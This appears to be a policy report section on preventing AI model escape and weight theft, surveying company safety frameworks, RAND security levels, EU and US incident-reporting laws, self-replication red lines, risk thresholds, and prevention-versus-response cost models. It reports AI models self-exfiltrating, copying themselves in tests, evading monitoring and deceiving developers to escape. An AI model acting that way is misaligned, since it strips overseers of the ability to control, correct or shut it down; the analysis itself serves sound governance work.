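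A scale that uses words instead of numbers can still show a change. For example, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the year's hacking incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to naming irreversible failures. OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if its harm would be felt at once or would be inevitable because no remedy is feasible. The harm must also be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. It keeps autonomous replication in a research category, partly because it considered the threat not yet well enough understood.

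OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of ability for each danger it tracks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so the rule requires precautions but does not ban such models. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged for the first time that one of its models had reached the Critical level, in hacking. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers.

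OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, describes three tiers of ability relevant to loss of control. In the highest tier, a model works on its own for long periods, and people cannot reliably tell from monitoring whether it is evading human control. An example is a model that can gather resources while people try to stop it.

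OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it gives no number for those levels. It must record why it accepted a risk and what could make that reasoning fail.

Some of OpenAI's newer precautions are more concrete than its frameworks. In November, OpenAI described a central control that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own. It would not stop a copy running on somebody else's computers.

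The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets critical levels of ability and recommends stronger security as models reach them. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The framework also covers models that might undermine human control. Like the other two companies, Google DeepMind asks for precautions but doesn't state what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

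### How well companies guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) provides the usual measure of how well model weights are protected. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
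| 3 | Organised criminals and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

These levels require precautions that will "probably" work, which is a much weaker demand than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. If a system has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each serious attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65 per cent. The levels also grade security mainly by the type of attacker, and a model with inside access and strong hacking skills does not clearly match any of these types.

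RAND's researchers considered level 5 out of reach at the time without help from governments. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for models that could automate AI research or help a well-funded team create new biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends protection against malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach level 4 itself. It plans to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in 2025, which were not designed to stop the most capable states, and to fund ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

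OpenAI's governance framework does not assign its security a RAND level. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and restricts outgoing connections by default. It tightened these controls while developing Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge from a list of controls how determined an attacker would have to be to get past them.

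Anthropic has admitted that its security was not good enough for its next generation of models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted it. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic therefore treated weak security as a reason to delay creating the weights, though the company alone decides when it is satisfied.

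### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. Signatories must also protect model weights against theft, including by insiders and by the model itself. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. The code therefore requires precautions and reports but lets each company decide what probability is tolerable.

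The code also has the clearest rule on escape. A company must send a first report within five days of learning of a serious security breach, which expressly includes exfiltration and self-exfiltration. Because the five days start only when the company finds out, the deadline would not have shortened the seven months Anthropic took to discover its January break-in.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

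In California, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Weight theft and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. If thieves copied a dangerous model and stored it without using it, California's rule on theft would not require a report, but the European code probably would. If a model escaped by deceiving its developer, the developer might have to report it under another category, which covers deception that subverts the developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk.

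New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban, so the final law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but does not forbid any particular outcome.

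### Red lines on self-replication

Some researchers want governments to forbid certain outcomes. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and many organisations asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and gave self-replication as an example. No treaty in force bans AI self-replication.

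The Beijing wording forbids an ability as well as an action, which is safer in principle because a regulator could act before any model escaped. But it would be difficult to apply now, because Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in the Palisade tests, is already public.

A ban on models copying themselves would be easier to define but would take effect only after a model had done so. To avoid this problem, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes requiring developers to prove in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will not cross certain lines, such as replicating themselves or breaking into other computers. A developer who could not provide the proof could not release the system. The rule might stop all release of highly capable systems for some time, which Russell would regard as a reason to build them differently.

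Company leaders have made two proposals that would move AI part of the way toward stricter standards, but neither is yet law. On 30 November, Amodei called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

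### Putting a number on AI risk

Russell has also suggested a limit on the chance that AI causes human extinction. He reasons that people demand a meltdown risk of about one in a million per year from a nuclear power station, so the risk of extinction from AI should be far lower, perhaps one in 100 million per year. If 20 models in use shared that limit equally, each would be allowed a risk of one in two billion per year.

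*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how companies could use such limits. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, while companies' current thresholds describe what a model can do. A model's abilities are easier to measure than its risk, but they matter only because of the harm that could follow. A company that starts from a risk threshold has to say how much risk it is willing to impose, and will find it harder to relax the limit once a valuable model is ready.

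Suppose that society tolerates a chance of one in 100,000 per year that an escaped model kills more than 1,000 people. If experts think that an escaped model of a certain ability would do so 1 per cent of the time, the chance of an escape must be below

0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000 per year. For a more capable model that would do so 10 per cent of the time, the limit is one in 10,000. The company can then ask which security measures would achieve that, and require them for every model of that ability.

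The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. If experts' estimates of the chance that an escaped model would kill more than 1,000 people range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the permitted chance of an escape ranges from one in 100 to one in 10,000. A company under commercial pressure could choose the figure that suits it. Before Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers put it nearer one in 100, and NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

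Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set ability thresholds, and that risk estimates inform but not determine decisions about a particular model. As the estimates became more reliable, companies could rely on them more directly. This is a sensible compromise, because a company that sets an ability threshold without estimating the risk has still accepted some level of risk without telling anyone what it is.

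When scientists could not agree on the chance that microbes would grow on Mars, COSPAR instead limited the number of spores on a spacecraft, which technicians could measure. AI regulators could similarly limit the share of staged thefts of model weights that a developer's monitors miss, or the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The data limit would be more dependable, because a real theft may differ from any that staff have staged.

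## What does prevention cost, and when is recovery the better aim?

A limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights also slows the researchers who work on those machines, and a stricter rule may keep a useful model off the market. Some critics of strict prevention argue that caution can itself do permanent harm. Others think the effort would do more good if it went into coping with a model's escape.

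### The cost of waiting

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has argued since the early 2000s that a general rule of precaution contradicts itself, because every option carries risks. In one of his examples, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but also delays effective ones, and some patients die waiting. A regulator who had to avoid every decision that might kill someone could neither approve a drug nor hold it back.

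Sunstein accepts narrower versions of the precautionary principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms, as long as regulators also count the harm that the precautions cause.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 1 per cent of these deaths, so that a year's delay costs 600,000 lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it breaks even when it lowers that chance by

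600,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000075,

or about one in 13,000. If the catastrophe would kill only a million people, the delay has to lower its chance by 60 percentage points. The cost of delay is therefore a strong argument against heavy precautions for moderate disasters and a weak one against precautions for disasters that threaten everyone.

Bostrom made a more extreme version of this comparison in 2003 by counting all the people who might live in the future. He argued that, by a utilitarian standard, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cared only about people alive today would accept a far shorter delay, since many of them would die waiting.

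These figures assume everyone waits. When Anthropic delayed training its next model for six weeks, its competitors kept working, so the public lost much less than six weeks of progress. Many precautions against escape also don't delay customers, who can use a model without having its weights.

A company can end its own pause whenever it likes. Ending it does not bring back anyone who died in the meantime, but it stops the loss from growing. Nobody has that option after an AI escapes. Legal restrictions and public hostility can last much longer than a company's pause. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give nuclear power as an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Nuclear accidents produced a backlash in many countries that, by most accounts, severely limited the use of nuclear power.

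### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a catastrophe counts as an infinite loss, as in the ruin argument, anyone who can describe one can dictate policy. Bostrom illustrated the general problem in a 2009 dialogue in which a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize is worth any sacrifice, however small the chance of winning it.

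A finite loss limits how much such a story can justify. Suppose somebody claims that a new model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone alive. The expected loss is

8,000,000,000 × 10⁻¹² = 0.008 lives.

American regulators have typically valued a life saved at roughly $10 million. That value would justify spending about $80,000 on the danger, but not $1 billion. If the chance of it were one in a million, the same method would justify spending $80 billion.

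The answer changes if the loss includes future generations. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. At that scale, even the one-in-a-trillion claim would justify spending $100 billion. The loss is still finite, but it is so large that nearly any story of catastrophe would again be enough to determine policy.

A stated threshold avoids this, because society can agree to ignore any danger less likely than, for example, one in 100 million. But splitting a danger into narrower scenarios can put each of them below the threshold. A thousand separate scenarios with a chance of one in a billion each add up to one in a million. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total for a group of scenarios, and somebody has to decide which scenarios belong together.

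Any threshold also has a price in principle. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every way of valuing risky choices has one of three unattractive features:

- It gives up a certain benefit, however good, for a minuscule chance of something vastly better.
- It passes up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a minuscule increase in risk.
- It ranks options in a circle, so that A is better than B, B is better than C, and yet A is not better than C.

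Ignoring small probabilities avoids the first problem but usually introduces the second. For practical purposes that seems a reasonable trade-off, though it leaves open how small a probability must be before we ignore it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can apply such a threshold to AI. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an exact model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, and a restriction could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

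They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements showed which.

The dangerous disposition in the earlier examples is a speculative risk in the same sense, because a model either has it or does not. That is a reason to investigate before a model can escape. Astronomers resolved their uncertainty only because they kept watching. A company's model weights can leak, as LLaMA's did, but how much harm an escaped model would do is speculative.

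### Resilience instead of restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most effort into resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with "nonproliferation", their term for policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models.

Critics of nonproliferation argue that it is hard to enforce because the methods for building capable models are widely known and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that it makes a society brittle. If the authorities rely on a few companies to keep dangerous abilities to themselves, a single leak defeats the policy, and other defences may have been neglected by then.

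Their preferred defences work at the point where harm would occur. If a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email filter can block the fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Laboratories that make DNA to order can likewise screen for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI.

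In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free programs have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and that these programs became mainly tools for defence. Controls on nuclear weapons had a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, which AI lacks. They expect restrictions on AI to gain a few months at most, and they fear that governments would need ever harsher measures to keep up. But they accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

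Security specialists disagree about whether defenders have the advantage. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated people from misusing models and wants policy to concentrate on the consequences. But he thinks AI currently favours attackers in computer security and may do so for some time.

A result from October 2026 supports him. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes a report of a test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used security repairs for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Repairing software is a central part of resilience, but in this test the repairs revealed which flaws to exploit.

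The case against nonproliferation is mostly about laws that restrict who may build or release a model. A company can lock up its own weights without a licensing system and without stopping anyone else from training a model. Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue that companies should tolerate theft, and they list stolen weights among the shocks a society should be ready for. Several measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and mandatory incident reporting, would help people respond to an escape.

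Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open releases because such releases spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. But they admit that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. A government that changed course could stop future releases but could not recall weights that were already public.

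In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, answers a different kind of sceptic, the "security doomer", who thinks that protecting AI from the most capable states is impossible or would slow research too much. Brundage agrees with much of this. He says a company that halved its research pace for the sake of security could not survive against its competitors, and he expects attempts to protect most research ideas to be too burdensome, because people can carry ideas out in their heads.

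Weights are a better target for prevention. The file is very large, and hardly anyone needs a copy, since even most of the company's researchers can work by sending requests to the model. Brundage compares weights with the secret keys that secure the world's websites. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them.

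Brundage wants stealing an AI model to cost an attacker much more than training a similar one. That is a demanding aim because some attackers have large budgets; the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing the necessary technology, and he would not apply it to every system.

### If an open model soon catches up

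Preventing a leak achieves less if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that the best open-weight model was four months behind on average. Epoch counted an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

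According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. In October 2026, Epoch put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.

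The true lag may be longer. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that companies do not always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. A single benchmark can be especially misleading. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known security flaws, but Epoch's broader measure put it months behind.

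To see why the lag matters, suppose that criminals with a leaked model do $100 million of extra damage a month until an equally capable open-weight model appears. After that, they no longer need the leaked one. Preventing the leak is then worth

damage per month × lag in months,

which is $400 million for a lag of four months and $2.4 billion for a lag of 24 months. If a security programme lowers the chance of a leak from 10 to 2 per cent, its expected benefit is 8 per cent of these amounts, or $32 million and $192 million. A programme that costs $100 million is worthwhile at the longer lag but not at the shorter one. It breaks even at 12.5 months.

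This calculation ignores what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose they start work when the closed model is ready, and the possible damage falls steadily from $100 million a month to nothing over a year. An immediate leak would cause $600 million of damage in total. If criminals had to wait four months for an open-weight equivalent, the total would be about $267 million.

| How the damage develops | Value of preventing a leak if the lag is 4 months | Value if the lag is 24 months |
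|---|---|---|
| It stays at $100 million a month | $400 million | $2.4 billion |
| It falls to zero over a year | $333 million | $600 million |

When defenders are active, a four-month lag brings more than half the benefit of a 24-month lag, because the early months are the most dangerous. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the help of the best closed models, and the benefit depends on whether they use that time.

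The delay gained by preventing a leak could matter most for the most dangerous models, whose harm may come all at once. Suppose a model could cause a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, and four months of preparation would lower the chance of this from 5 to 4 per cent. The delay would then save a million lives on average. For a model that writes slightly better advertisements, the same delay would prevent almost no harm. If nobody used the time to prepare, however, preventing the leak would only postpone the risk until an open-weight model caught up.

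Average lags may also be a poor guide to the most dangerous systems. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a preliminary assessment in July, UK and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model whose developer had promised to publish the weights, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

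Developers of open-weight models can also choose to wait. According to Axios, Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3. Two months later, Epoch was describing it as an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. If the weights leaked first, no one could make that decision.

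Finally, two models with equal abilities may behave differently. If a closed model escaped because it was misaligned, the release of a well-behaved open-weight model four months later would not make the escape harmless. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a better guide to the harm from a theft by criminals than to the harm from a self-exfiltration.

### Preventing an escape or responding to one

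Suppose that a government can spend a fixed sum on making an escape less likely or on noticing and countering one faster. The expected loss is

p × L × (1 − a × d × s).

Here p is the chance of an escape, L is the harm it would do if nobody responded, and a is the share of that harm that people could still avert after the escape. The probability of detecting the escape is d, and s is the share of the avertable harm that responders avert once they know.

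In this invented example, L is $100 billion and p is 10 per cent. People would notice 40 per cent of escapes in time and then avert half the loss. The money could either halve the chance of an escape to 5 per cent, or raise the share of escapes noticed in time to 90 per cent and the share of the loss that responders avert to 80 per cent. The table gives the expected loss in each case.

| Share of harm still avertable after an escape | No extra spending | Spending on prevention | Spending on detection and response |
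|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 80% | $8.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 100% | $8 billion | $4 billion | $2.8 billion |

Detection and response are better than prevention only if people could avert more than about 81 per cent of the harm. This threshold depends on how much the money lowers the chance of an escape. If prevention is already good, so that the same sum lowers the chance only from 10 to 8 per cent, the threshold falls to 36 per cent. If the sum would cut the chance to 1 per cent, prevention is better in every row.

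Splitting the money may be best if the first spending on each programme achieves the most. Suppose half the sum lowers the chance of an escape to 7 per cent, while the other half raises detection to 80 per cent and the share averted to 70 per cent. If 80 per cent of the harm can be averted, the expected loss is about $3.9 billion, lower than with either programme alone.

The share of harm that can still be averted after an escape depends on the kind of escape. It is high for a weak model on hijacked television boxes, or a large model that has just started running in a cooperative company's data centre, because most of the harm has not happened yet. It is close to zero if a hostile state runs the model, or if the model can cause its worst harm before anyone could react.

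People can prepare in advance to make more losses of control reversible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides losses of control into those that would be "extremely costly" to reverse and those that would be "impossible" to reverse. Gruetzemacher wants engineers to move scenarios from the second group to the first. For example, people could keep physical switches that quickly shut down power plants, and the hardware in autonomous machines could enforce permission codes. He argues that such measures are politically easier than slowing AI development.

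Gruetzemacher also wants reserves of food, medicine and electricity, so that a society could survive shutting down its own networks. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown in time if they expected the damage to be manageable.

His framework leaves out detection, but the expected loss in the formula depends heavily on it. If these measures raised the avertable share from zero to 50 per cent while detection and response stayed as poor as they were at the start of the example, the expected loss would fall only from $10 billion to $9 billion. With the better detection and response, it would fall to $6.4 billion.

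The comparison so far covers one developer's model, but detection and response would also help against models that other companies lose, states steal or developers publish. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that somebody else's model causes the same harm, the expected number of such events rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Prevention at the first company lowers that number only to 0.25, while better detection and response reduce the harm from all of the events. The dividing line then falls from 81 to about 30 per cent.

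If people could avert half the harm, for example, the expected loss would be $22.5 billion with prevention at the first company and $19.2 billion with detection and response. If they could avert none of it, the expected loss would be $25 billion with prevention at the first company and the full $30 billion with detection and response. Reducing the $25 billion much further would require the other developers to secure their models too.
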